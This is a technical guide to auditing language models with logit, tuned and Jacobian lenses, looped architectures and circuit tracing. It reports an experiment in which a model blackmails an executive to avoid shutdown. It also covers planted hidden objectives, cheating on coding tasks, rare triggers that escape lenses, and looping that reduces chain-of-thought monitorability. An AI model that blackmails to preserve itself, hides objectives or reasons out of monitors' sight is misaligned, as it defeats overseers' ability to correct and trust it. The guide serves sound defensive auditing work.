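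Any trained model has a lower loss after its last layer than after its first, so an overall drop is weak evidence that later layers only refine the answer. Small improvements at nearly every layer would be better evidence. It would be evidence against this view if a layer wrote something other than a guess about the next token, and later layers needed it. For example, to work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, a model might write 21, then 42, then 49. Writing 42 does not improve the guess, but later layers need it to reach 49. Finding that harder problems take more layers would not settle the question, because refining a guess may also take more layers when the problem is hard.

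### Three lenses

The logit lens, which nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, is the procedure above. With W for the unembedding matrix, the prediction at layer l is

softmax(W norm(h(l)))

The logit lens needs no training and takes one matrix multiplication per layer. It decodes each intermediate state as if the remaining layers added nothing, so it works only where that state already uses the same directions as the final one. In early layers, it often returns fragments of words.

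The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues first corrects the state with a matrix A and a vector b, learned separately for each layer:

softmax(W norm(A(l) h(l) + b(l)))

Training keeps the model frozen and adjusts A and b to minimize the KL divergence of the lens's prediction from the model's final prediction.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a third kind at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates how a small change to the residual stream at layer l and position t would shift the final residual stream at that position and at every later one. This effect is a matrix of derivatives. They average it over positions and over 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each, which gives one matrix per layer:

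J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t), over all t′ ≥ t

The lens is then softmax(W norm(J(l) h(l))).

With a single layer g left to run, the final state is h + g(h), and its matrix of derivatives with respect to h is I + J_g, where I is the identity. The logit lens keeps I and drops J_g. Suppose an earlier layer has written "Mars" along a direction that has no effect on the logits through the unembedding, and g copies it into one that raises the logit for "Mars". The J-lens then shows "Mars", but the logit lens does not. If g did this on only one prompt in a thousand, however, averaging over prompts would shrink the signal a thousandfold, so a concept that a model expresses only after a rare trigger could be almost invisible to a J-lens fitted on ordinary text.

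The tuned lens and the J-lens both apply one fixed map per layer, but they can give very different readings. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, explains why. The tuned lens is fitted to the final output, so it learns what usually follows from a state, including what later layers have yet to compute. If states containing "France" usually lead to "Paris" on questions about capitals, the tuned lens can report "Paris" before any layer has computed it. The J-lens uses derivatives, so it measures only what a slightly stronger "France" would make the model more likely to say.

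Gurnee and colleagues' comparison supports this. One of their prompts requires the model to identify Mars before giving its colour. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the model. Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with a known but unstated intermediate. The J-lens did best on all six and the tuned lens did worst overall, though the J-lens only narrowly beat the logit lens on two-hop facts and associations.

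In the first third of the model, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the vector b, which is the same for every input, so its predictions there mostly reflected which outputs are common. The ranking reverses for predicting the model's final output, where the tuned lens is best at every depth and the J-lens is worst through most of the network.

The J-lens may not work as well on small models. *J-Lens A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, a LessWrong post, reports that the logit lens beat it at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with large production models and say they do not know how their findings change with size. Before relying on either lens, an auditor should try both on questions whose intermediate steps are known.

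### What the second half of a model does

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), Csordás, Manning and Potts tested whether later layers build new results or only adjust the prediction. They mostly used Llama 3.1 70B but also reported results from other Llama and Qwen models, including Qwen 3.

They first compared the size of each layer's update with the size of the residual stream. The ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. The direction of the updates changed at about the same depth. In much of the first half, updates pointed partly against the stream, which Csordás and colleagues interpret as erasing features. Later updates pointed partly along it, strengthening what was already there. These measurements are weak evidence by themselves. Hinostroza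 and colleagues proved that a small update can matter a great deal, and a layer that erases one feature while writing another may appear only to erase.

Skipping layers provides stronger evidence. Csordás and colleagues skipped each layer in turn and measured how much the update of every later layer changed, relative to its normal size. Skipping a layer in the second half hardly affected the layers after it, but changed the final prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. So the late layers matter, but they work largely independently of one another. This would also explain why swapping neighbouring layers does so little damage.

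In a second version, they skipped a layer only for tokens up to a chosen position and measured the effect only on the tokens after it. Skipping most layers in the second half made almost no difference, except for a few at the very top. Later tokens can use computation from earlier tokens only through attention, so the result suggests that late layers mainly serve the current prediction and write little that later tokens reuse. The logit lens results also changed at about the depth where the effect on later tokens faded. The lens's KL divergence from the final prediction began to fall, and its top five tokens began to match the model's.

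Most of these measurements used ten random problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Csordás and colleagues took the largest effect over all positions and prompts to catch layers that are needed only occasionally, but ten prompts of one kind could easily miss such a layer.

They also tested whether models rely on later layers for harder problems. If a model solves a problem in steps, each step has to run in a later layer than the one whose result it uses, so later layers should matter more in longer problems. They took 20 questions at each difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and 20 for each number of steps in MQuAKE, a set of questions that chain facts together. The average depth of the influential layers stayed about the same as the difficulty or number of steps increased. In Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced the residual stream of one token at a time with an uninformative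 average. In an arithmetic problem, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the model and very little afterwards. If the model had worked through the sum layer by layer, the numbers used in later steps should have stayed important for longer.

The last experiment compared two independently trained models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B with 28 layers and Qwen 2.5 14B with 48. Csordás and colleagues fitted a linear map from every layer of the small model to every layer of the large one. The best predictions came from layers at the same relative depth, and they conclude that the larger model stretches the same computation over more layers. The result does not establish this. Even the best-matching layer of the small model can leave much of the large model's layer unpredicted, and any property that changes steadily with depth in both models would produce the same pattern.

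The architecture also does not force models to use a fixed depth. Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics problems and found that later steps in the computation used more layers, although they checked this on only four examples.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

Two later studies give different answers. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) applied similar methods to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They define effective depth as the layer at which a model switches from building features to refining its prediction, and locate that switch in three ways. The table gives the results for the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B on a commonsense test, school mathematics and a high-school mathematics competition. Layer numbers start at zero, and the fraction of total depth is in brackets.

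| Sign of the switch | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates begin to strengthen the stream on average | 27 (0.58) | 30 (0.65) | 30 (0.65) |
| KL from the final prediction falls below half its maximum | 40 (0.85) | 40 (0.85) | 42 (0.90) |
| Overlap with the final top five tokens exceeds 0.3 | 45 (0.96) | 45 (0.96) | 45 (0.96) |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the fraction stays roughly constant across tasks and model sizes, and between ordinary models and ones trained to write long reasoning. They therefore attribute the better reasoning of the latter to longer text rather than deeper computation for each token. But the three signs place the switch at depths that differ by more than a third of the network. In a 1.5B model, one of them placed it at 75% of the depth on HellaSwag but at 7% on GSM8K. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the lens measures are somewhat unstable.

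In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) controlled difficulty more tightly. They generated short family stories, each ending in an unfinished phrase such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". To complete the phrase, a model must combine two to ten relationships from the story. The answer is a single token, so the model must give it without writing out any steps. They applied the logit lens to models with up to 14 billion parameters, using 100 stories for each number of relationships.

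In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the right answer began to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference. Curth and colleagues also traced where the models held information about a relationship by changing that relationship in a story, then copying single hidden states from the original run into the changed one. In longer stories, the information generally left the original word and spread to later tokens at an earlier layer than in shorter ones.

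Curth and colleagues suspect that Hu and colleagues missed the effect because they averaged over many tokens and compared loosely defined levels of difficulty. This is plausible because most tokens in a worked solution are easy to predict however hard the problem is, so the few that need more layers have little influence on the average. But Curth and colleagues call their own evidence for pretrained models limited, and the finding that easy answers become readable in earlier layers is equally consistent with refinement and step-by-step computation.

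Curth and colleagues found that in almost all the models, the probability on family relations dipped near the output and the prediction became more spread out. This also complicates Lad and colleagues' proposal that the last layers simply sharpen a guess. Curth and colleagues suggest that these layers may be correcting overconfidence.

### A layer at which the answer is fixed

In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) claim that each model commits to an answer at one layer on multiple-choice questions. They used the logit lens to rank the four option letters at every layer. The hard decision layer is the one where the eventual answer's average rank improves most. They tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 100 questions from each of four datasets.

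In Qwen3-4B this was layer 25 of 36 on every dataset. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy measured with the lens jumped at that layer from 26%, roughly chance, to 87%, close to the model's final accuracy of 86%. In Mistral it was layer 20 of 32 on every dataset. In Llama-3.1-8B and Granite, it was the same layer on all but one dataset.

Every model has a decision layer by definition, because some layer must show the largest improvement. The size and consistency of that improvement are more interesting, and they vary. On three of the four datasets, Llama's final accuracy was 14 to 17 percentage points higher than its accuracy after the decision layer, so many of its answers were still changing. On the fourth, accuracy fell by 9 points after the decision layer, although with 100 questions a difference of that size could be due to chance.

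Results with different option labels suggest that the decision layer is where the answer becomes readable as a letter. With options labelled A to D, Qwen's accuracy on the QASC dataset was 70% after layer 25 and 72% at the end. With Roman numerals on the same questions, accuracy was 57% after layer 25 and 77% at the end. If the model chose between the answers themselves at layer 25, relabelling them should not leave 20 points still to gain. The model may have settled on the content earlier and converted it into a label afterwards. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal propose pruning the layers after the decision layer, but warn that this could reduce accuracy when the prompt format changes. The same risk gives auditors a reason to keep reading predictions past that layer.

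They also report that fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, did not move the layer, except for Llama on one dataset. Curth and colleagues also found that LoRA had little effect on how early answers became readable. When they retrained all the weights, however, answers became readable much earlier, and harder stories took visibly more layers. After any heavy fine-tuning, an auditor should therefore recheck the depth at which answers appear.

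All four studies find a change in the later part of the network, but they place it anywhere from the middle to within a few layers of the output. They measure different events: updates starting to reinforce the residual stream, a task's vocabulary becoming readable, one option letter gaining a lead over the others, and the full distribution approaching its final form. The model continues computing after each of these events.

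### Intermediate results in late layers

The strongest evidence against pure refinement comes from the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues used it to track the rank of each result as Claude Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The number 21 reached first place at about 71% of the model's depth, 42 followed about eight percentage points later, and 49 reached first place only in the final layers. Copying activations between runs confirmed that these were the depths at which each result affected the answer.

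They also changed intermediate results directly. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the "spider" component of the stream with an "ant" component, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

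Swapping "spider" took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier than swapping "8". If the "spider" direction already contained some "8" and so changed the answer directly, both swaps should work at the same depth. According to the outside review, the difference is good evidence that the model computes the intermediate first and then uses it. "Spider" is an intermediate step rather than a guess about the next token, so these layers are doing something other than refining such a guess. Attribution graphs, a different method, show similar two-step computations.

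This seems to contradict Csordás and colleagues, who found no sign of step-by-step computation in the second half of Llama. The models and tasks differ, however. GSM8K solutions write out their intermediate results, which leaves less to compute internally at any one token. Gurnee and colleagues found that suppressing the J-lens directions in Sonnet 4.5 damaged GSM8K scores much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. The test that erased tokens could also miss late steps. If all the numbers have reached the last position by the middle of the model, erasing them from their original positions has no effect, even if several steps remain to be computed at the last position. The result of the test that skipped layers is harder to reconcile with late step-by-step computation. Testing a larger set of problems answered without written steps would help resolve the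 disagreement.

### Finding what a model does not say

A lens can show an auditor that an answer ranked first at an intermediate layer but not at the output. In the most striking case from Curth and colleagues, Phi-4-Reasoning ranked the right answer first for up to 50% of the ten-step stories at intermediate layers, but for only 10% at the output, where its top token was often a blank line to fill in. The model was not concealing the answer. Its developers had trained it for a different prompt format, and Curth and colleagues think this may be part of the cause. A gap between intermediate and final predictions is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove concealment.

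Gurnee and colleagues also tested the J-lens on a model with a planted objective. Its developers had trained it to please supposed biases in the system that graded it, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this from users. At the start of its responses, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 tokens on all three kinds of prompt tested, including unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared in a comparison model without the objective, and the logit lens showed neither word in the model with it. This is promising, but the researchers knew which two words to look for. An auditor without that knowledge has to pick them out of long lists, at many layers and positions, made up mostly of words such as "assistant" and "chat".

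A second model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" ranked highly at the start of its responses and almost never did in the comparison model. But many of these words were already present when the model had only been trained on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning on real coding tasks. They may therefore partly reflect a subject the model has learned about rather than a plan to deceive in that response.

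The J-lens had more modest success in an independent test by a commenter on *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, who used it on Qwen2.5-7B to detect when the model silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746 on held-out data, compared with 0.690 for a baseline that analysed only the words in the transcript, but the difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance. On control inputs with nothing to find, the lens scored 0.591, which the commenter counts as chance. The review expects the lens both to miss concepts and to produce false positives, and considers these errors more of a problem for interventions than for reading.

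A workable procedure is as follows.

1. Choose positions near the decision, such as the last token of the prompt, the first tokens of the response, and the ends of sentences or documents the model has just read.
2. Read many layers, from about a third of the way through to the output, and keep the ranks of at least the top 25 tokens. A result may lead for only a short stretch, as 21 did for about 8% of the model's depth, so reading at one layer can easily miss it.
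3. Use the logit lens and the J-lens together. Keep the tuned lens for predicting the output.
4. Repeat the readings on an earlier version of the model, or on matched prompts without the suspected property, and count how often unrelated words of similar frequency appear.
5. Remove or exchange the direction that the lens has identified, and check whether the behaviour changes more than it does for a random direction of the same size.

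The last step matters because a lens, like a probe, shows only what is decodable. Gurnee and colleagues showed this with passages in Spanish. The J-lens showed "Spanish" about equally often whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage, or spot a sentence in another language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed which language and author the model named. It did not affect the continuation, which stayed in fluent Spanish, or the model's ability to spot the sentence in another language.

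Interventions can also mislead. In a test where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, Gurnee and colleagues removed directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The share of responses that called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 to 13. This suggests that recognising the test had been restraining the model. The outside review points out a simpler possibility, that the removal makes the model less likely to write those words, and what it writes influences what it does next. Repeating the intervention with the written reasoning held fixed would help separate the two explanations.

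Lenses also detect only what lies close to single tokens. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as two separate words that the auditor has to connect. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three relate. The J-lens directions active at any one time account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, so the lens misses most of what a model represents.

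Some of that unseen information controls behaviour. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, so it was using the number of characters. Yet no number appeared in the J-lens until someone asked for the count. A harmful behaviour that a model has practised just as thoroughly could also be missing from the lens, so finding nothing suspicious there does not rule it out.

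## Auditing models that run the same layers several times

Lys and colleagues gained little from repeating layers in models trained to run each layer once. Looped models are trained with the repetition built in. A typical one has a few opening layers, a block of layers that runs several times for each token, and a few closing layers before the unembedding. Some loop the whole stack.

### What repetition does and does not prove

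Let x be the output of the opening layers, h(t) the residual stream after t passes through the shared block, and F everything the block does in one pass. Then

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x)

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of loop. A re-read loop starts with random numbers in h and supplies x on every pass. A carry loop uses x only as the starting state, so the update becomes h(t+1) = F(h(t)) and later passes can use only the information about the prompt that remains in h.

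The equation shows only that the same function, F, runs on each pass. The passes could refine a guess or carry out an algorithm step by step. To find the square root of x, F could replace h with the average of h and x/h. For x = 2 and a start of 1, the passes give 1.5, 1.417 and 1.414, each closer to the true value. F could also carry out the next operation in a calculation on each pass. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it would give the intermediate results 21 and 42, then the answer, 49.

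*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) proves that loops of the second kind are possible. For any ordinary transformer that writes m tokens of reasoning, there is a looped transformer with only a constant number of extra layers that can reach the same output in m passes, if it also gets m blank tokens to work in. The theorem does not show that training would find such a model.

### GPT-6 Astra and the dispute over unwritten reasoning

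Dehghani and colleagues introduced looping in 2018 with the Universal Transformer. In 2025 Geiping and colleagues applied it to Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter language model whose four-layer block ran 32 times on average during training.

In September 2026 the technology publication *The Information*, citing an anonymous source, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses "recurrent depth", another name for looping. Hashim (2026) notes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny the report. Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". Kahn (2026) reports in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, and that Pachocki promised more details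 later. On 5 December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" looped.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that a transformer can perform only so many steps in sequence before it has to write a token. Long reasoning must therefore pass through the written text, or chain of thought, where a monitor can read it. Extra passes raise that limit, so the worry is that a model could do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, said that the report, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

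One reply is that the number of sequential steps matters, regardless of how a model reaches it. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* relays the argument that a 32-layer model looped twice is not inherently harder to monitor than a 64-layer model run once. That is a good reason to regulate depth instead of looping. But looping adds depth without more weights, and in some models an operator can add passes after training, so depth may grow faster once companies adopt looping. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure of how much sequential computation a model can do without writing it out, which developers can calculate from the design before training. Publishing this figure would let outsiders check claims like Pachocki's, which requires knowing the depth of both models.

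Another reply is that written reasoning is becoming less informative anyway. Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models which predict text better also reason better without writing, and that some architectural changes add to this. Avoiding loops would therefore at most slow the trend. Astra's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's chain of thought reveals less about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models did. Either architecture or better text prediction could explain this decline, because Astra may differ from its predecessors in both.

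### What Inkling 2 Mini's developer measured

Thinking Machines released an openly looped model, Inkling 2 Mini, in November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim*, says it has four blocks of six layers. The first and last blocks run once and the middle two run three times, so the model applies 48 layers to each token using the weights of 24. A version without loops cost 7.5% less to train but needed 140% more computing power in use to match it.

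To study monitoring, the company also trained a research variant that can run different numbers of passes. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports these results for the variant:

- *Ability without written reasoning.* The length of task that the model could do without a chain of thought, measured in human working time, rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three. On a test of serial reasoning, scores kept improving up to ten passes, twice as many as in training.
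- *Monitorability.* The chain of thought became shorter with more passes but stayed legible. Scores on tests of agentic sabotage did not trend upwards.
- *Reasoning and knowledge.* More passes improved results on long-context tests but not on tests of factual knowledge.

If the variant has Inkling's layout, going from one pass to three doubles the number of layer applications, from 24 to 48. In that case, the 2.3-fold gain in task length is roughly what we would expect from the argument about depth. The text's legibility is only partly reassuring, because a monitor reading the shorter text may miss steps that the model used to write down. The sabotage result is more directly relevant to safety, but it comes from one research model and may not hold for a more capable one.

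A looped model can still write more than its competitors. Artificial Analysis (2026), in *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer*, found that Inkling wrote about 38% more tokens than Qwen3.8 27B to reach the same overall score, though Qwen used about 2.8 times as much computing power.

The results on knowledge fit the lookup view, since a second pass searches the same table and finds no new facts. But extra passes can help the model combine facts already in the prompt.

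### Do the states settle?

A state h\* is a fixed point if F(h\*, x) = h\*, so that another pass leaves it unchanged. If the state differs from h\* by a small error e, one more pass turns the error into about Je, where J is the matrix of F's derivatives at h\*. If the state is a single number, J is also a single number, and J = 0.5 halves the error on every pass. J = −0.5 also halves it, but the state alternates between the two sides of h\*. With J = −1 the state cycles between two values forever, and with J = 1.1 it moves steadily away from h\*.

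A model's state can also move through a cycle within each pass, returning to the same point at the end. Olszowiec and colleagues cite work by Blayney and colleagues that found this in Huginn and in a Llama model converted to loop, though not in the Ouro family. Each layer in the shared block approached its own fixed point, and every pass repeated stages like those of an ordinary model. An auditor should therefore not assume that early passes build features and late passes refine the prediction, since both may happen in every pass.

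Olszowiec and colleagues studied eight looped models. They counted a token's state as settled if its last steps were less than a quarter the size of its first ones. They also recorded the pass after which the top prediction stopped changing and the pass that best predicted the next token of the prompt. The table omits the two Ouro models tuned for reasoning.

| Model | Type of loop | Tokens whose state settles | Answer tokens decided on the first pass | Best pass for predicting the prompt |
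|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | Carry | 10–19% | 76–89% | 3 or 4 of 6 |
| Ouro-2.6B | Carry | 93–96% | 76–89% | 4 of 6 |
| LoopUS | Carry | 98–100% | 33% | Little difference |
| Huginn | Re-read | 98–100% | 33% | Improves steadily |
| Parcae and Rec-OLMo | Re-read | 98–100% | 76–89% | Improves, then levels off |

(The 76–89% is a range across six models, not a separate measurement for each.)

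A model's state and its answer don't always settle together. Ouro-1.4B usually keeps its first answer while its state keeps changing. Huginn's states settle, but its top prediction changes about one and a half times per token as they settle.

In the models where the top token is fixed early, 73–88% of the change in the output distribution came afterwards, and the gap between the top two tokens kept growing. This looks like refinement, but the average may again hide the few tokens that need several passes. In most of these models, the top token did not change more often on harder problems. The number of changes per token differed by less than 0.08 between the easiest and hardest levels of a mathematics test.

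### When extra passes make the answer worse

Running the layers more times can make a model's predictions worse, so not every pass refines the guess. Ouro's developers trained it with four passes. When Olszowiec and colleagues ran Ouro-1.4B with six, its accuracy at predicting the prompt fell from 0.605 to 0.580.

Additional loops can lower a model's accuracy because later updates overwrite useful intermediate states. Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) call this "latent overthinking" in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*. They tested TRM, a small looped puzzle solver, on very hard sudokus. It solved 62.2% of them after 18 rounds of updates but only 58.1% after 72. In the five rounds after it first solved a puzzle, the change in its state shrank to 3% of the state's size, but the change then grew to 10% and stayed there. The model began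 to lose solutions after nine rounds and had lost 19.7% of them after 36, so an auditor who ran only five extra rounds would have concluded that it was stable.

Li and colleagues reduced the problem by changing how one round feeds the next. In TRM, the block's new output z(t) simply becomes the next state. Their version moves only part of the way towards it:

h(t) = h(t−1) + γ(t) (z(t) − h(t−1))

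The model learns how to set γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1. When γ(t) is near zero, the old state carries over almost unchanged. Every puzzle this version solved was still solved 36 rounds later. Both systems have about 7 million parameters and neither is a language model, so the percentages do not apply to models like Astra.

Training affects whether a model keeps its answer on later passes. In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to simulate a simple machine and answer on pass 32. The models were fully correct on that pass but kept only 22% of their answers by pass 64. Training on one randomly chosen position per example, instead of always the last, raised this to 99.8%, so looping does not inevitably make a model lose its answers.

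Later passes can also be useful in a model that appears to overthink. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, one of the models tuned for reasoning, predicted prompts worse at its last pass than at its first. Yet *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (Zhang, 2026) raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 61.88% to 73.33% by using the contrast between its final prediction and one from an earlier pass to choose tokens. This suggests that later passes tend to move the prediction in a helpful direction when the model is writing an answer, which an auditor would miss by measuring only how well it predicts prompts.

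### Which tools carry over

A lens is easier to apply to a looped model because every pass ends at the same place in the network. An auditor can send the state after any pass through the closing layers and the unembedding. Olszowiec and colleagues say this needs no approximation. Their claim is most convincing for models trained with varying numbers of passes. If training only used the output of the third pass, the closing layers may not be able to decode the output of the first.

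Readings between passes can still be confusing. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for intermediate results in Huginn on arithmetic problems. The readings oscillated from one layer of the block to the next and showed no clear chain of steps. The Jacobian lens also has trouble with loops. Olszowiec and colleagues cite a study by Wang and Reid in which it broke down at the boundaries between Ouro's passes and worked for only about two passes in Huginn.

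Deletion and interchange need new definitions when a model runs the same layers several times. Suppose the earlier pair of layers, in which f multiplies its input by 1.1 and g by 1.2, runs three times.

| Change | Result | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30x | |
| Skip f on one pass | 2.09x | Whether f matters on that pass |
| Skip f on every pass | 1.73x | Whether the model needs f at all |
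| Run two passes instead of three | 1.74x | Whether the model needs the third pass |
| Swap f and g on every pass | 2.30x | Whether their order within the block matters |

Swapping two whole passes tests nothing, because both use the same weights. Skipping a layer on a single pass can understate its importance, since the same layer may do the missing work on the next pass. Damage may be especially hard to detect in re-read loops. In Olszowiec and colleagues' study, random noise fifty times the size of the starting state left the re-read models largely unaffected, while noise four times its size made every carry model produce broken or unrelated text. But re-read loops already start from random numbers, so the result does not show that they would recover from a change made halfway through.

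Looped models can also contain circuits that are impossible in an ordinary model. For example, the two attention heads that together perform induction can be in the same layer, with one acting on the first pass and the other on the second. A circuit diagram therefore has to label each part with its pass as well as its layer.

It is an open question whether one probe or sparse autoencoder can work for every pass. Olszowiec and colleagues found that attention heads kept their roles across passes, which supports using one tool for all of them. But a head with a fixed role can still read different information as the state changes. On the first pass, no model gave the answer in a passage more attention than it would have received if attention were spread evenly. Within two more passes, Ouro-1.4B's attention to the answer had risen sixteenfold, to about twice the even level. *Rectifying Latent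 Dynamics inside Looped Transformers* (2026) also reports a large first update followed by a persistent drift, so a tool fitted only to late passes may fail on the first. A sensible test is to fit one tool on activations from all passes and a separate tool for each pass, then compare their errors on new prompts.

Probes on a loop also need controls. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima trained a tiny looped model on a task whose input could leak the reward, then fitted a probe at every pass. Every probe scored perfectly, but so did probes on the model before that training and probes on the input embedding alone. The scores therefore reflected what was in the input and were not evidence of what the loop had computed.

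The number of passes can change a model's safety. Ouro's developers reported that the model became safer with more passes, even beyond the four used in training. A safety result with four passes may therefore not hold with two. Auditors should test the model with the number of passes it will use when deployed, and across the whole permitted range if an operator can change that number.

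## Tracing a circuit and checking that it explains the behaviour

On the circuit view, an auditor can find out which parts of a model produced an answer and what those parts passed to one another, whereas deleting layers and reading intermediate predictions can show only where in the model the answer forms. The auditor treats the model as a graph. Its nodes are parts such as attention heads and MLPs, and its edges carry one part's output to another part's input. A circuit is a small piece of that graph that still produces the behaviour when everything else is ablated.

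### Induction heads

An induction head depends on a previous-token head, which sits in an earlier layer and marks each token with the one before it. Suppose a text mentions "Ms Okafor" early on and has just reached "Ms" again. The induction head attends to the token marked as following "Ms" and copies it, which raises the logit for "Okafor" even if the name never appeared in training.

Suppose the mark gives "Okafor" an attention score of 8, while 50 other positions each score 2. Softmax then puts 89% of the attention on "Okafor". Without the previous-token head, every position scores 2 and "Okafor" gets 2%.

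*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) tested for induction heads by giving a model repeated sequences of random tokens. It checked whether a head attended to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and whether the head raised that token's logit. Because the tokens were random, no stored phrase could supply the continuation. A head that passes is therefore carrying out a procedure, which is hard to explain on the lookup view.

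### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues went on to trace a longer circuit in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each. Their prompts were unfinished sentences, for example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Here the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. It preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average. The circuit they found has 26 heads, and its main steps are these:

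1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads supply the same information by attending to the token after the first "John".
2. At the last token, "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and copy this information into the queries of the next group of heads.
3. Name-mover heads at the last token attend to the names in the sentence and copy what they attend to. The altered queries steer them away from "John", so they mostly copy "Mary".

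Some of the other heads lower the logit of whichever name they attend to, which works against the right answer. The induction heads unexpectedly supply a position here instead of predicting the next token. An auditor who has labelled a head on one task should therefore not assume it does the same thing on another.

Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. When they added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model preferred the wrong name, "John", 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. This meets Sharkey and colleagues' standard of using a mechanism to predict behaviour, although Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such sentences without the circuit.

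The account is incomplete because it leaves all the MLPs running without explaining what they do. The model fails the task if every MLP after the first is ablated.

### How to trace a circuit

1. Choose a behaviour and a number that measures it. For the sentence about the drink, this is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".
2. Write contrast prompts that keep everything the same except the information of interest. Wang and colleagues used the same sentence templates with three unrelated names, so the grammar still called for a name but no name was repeated.
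3. Patch activations. Run the model on a contrast prompt and save each part's output. Then run it on the original prompt, overwrite one part's output with the saved one, and record how far the logit difference falls.
4. Find the edges that matter. Patching a head's whole output affects every later part that reads it. Path patching changes only what one chosen later part receives. Start from the logits, find the heads that affect them directly, then find the heads that affect those, and so on back to the input.
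5. Test the circuit alone by ablating everything outside it. Then ablate the circuit and leave the rest running.

Patching every part separately is slow in a large model. A faster method estimates each part's effect as (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a, where a is the part's normal output, a′ is its output on the contrast prompt and m is the measured number. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every part of the model. The formula assumes small, roughly linear effects, so an auditor should check the highest-ranked parts by actually patching them.

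The contrast prompts determine what the search can find. Using three unrelated names removes the information about which name is repeated, but every prompt still contains names. Heads that only make the model produce some name will look unimportant, because they do the same thing on both prompts.

### Measuring faithfulness

Faithfulness is the share of a model's performance that the circuit reproduces by itself:

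(circuit − fully ablated) / (full model − fully ablated)

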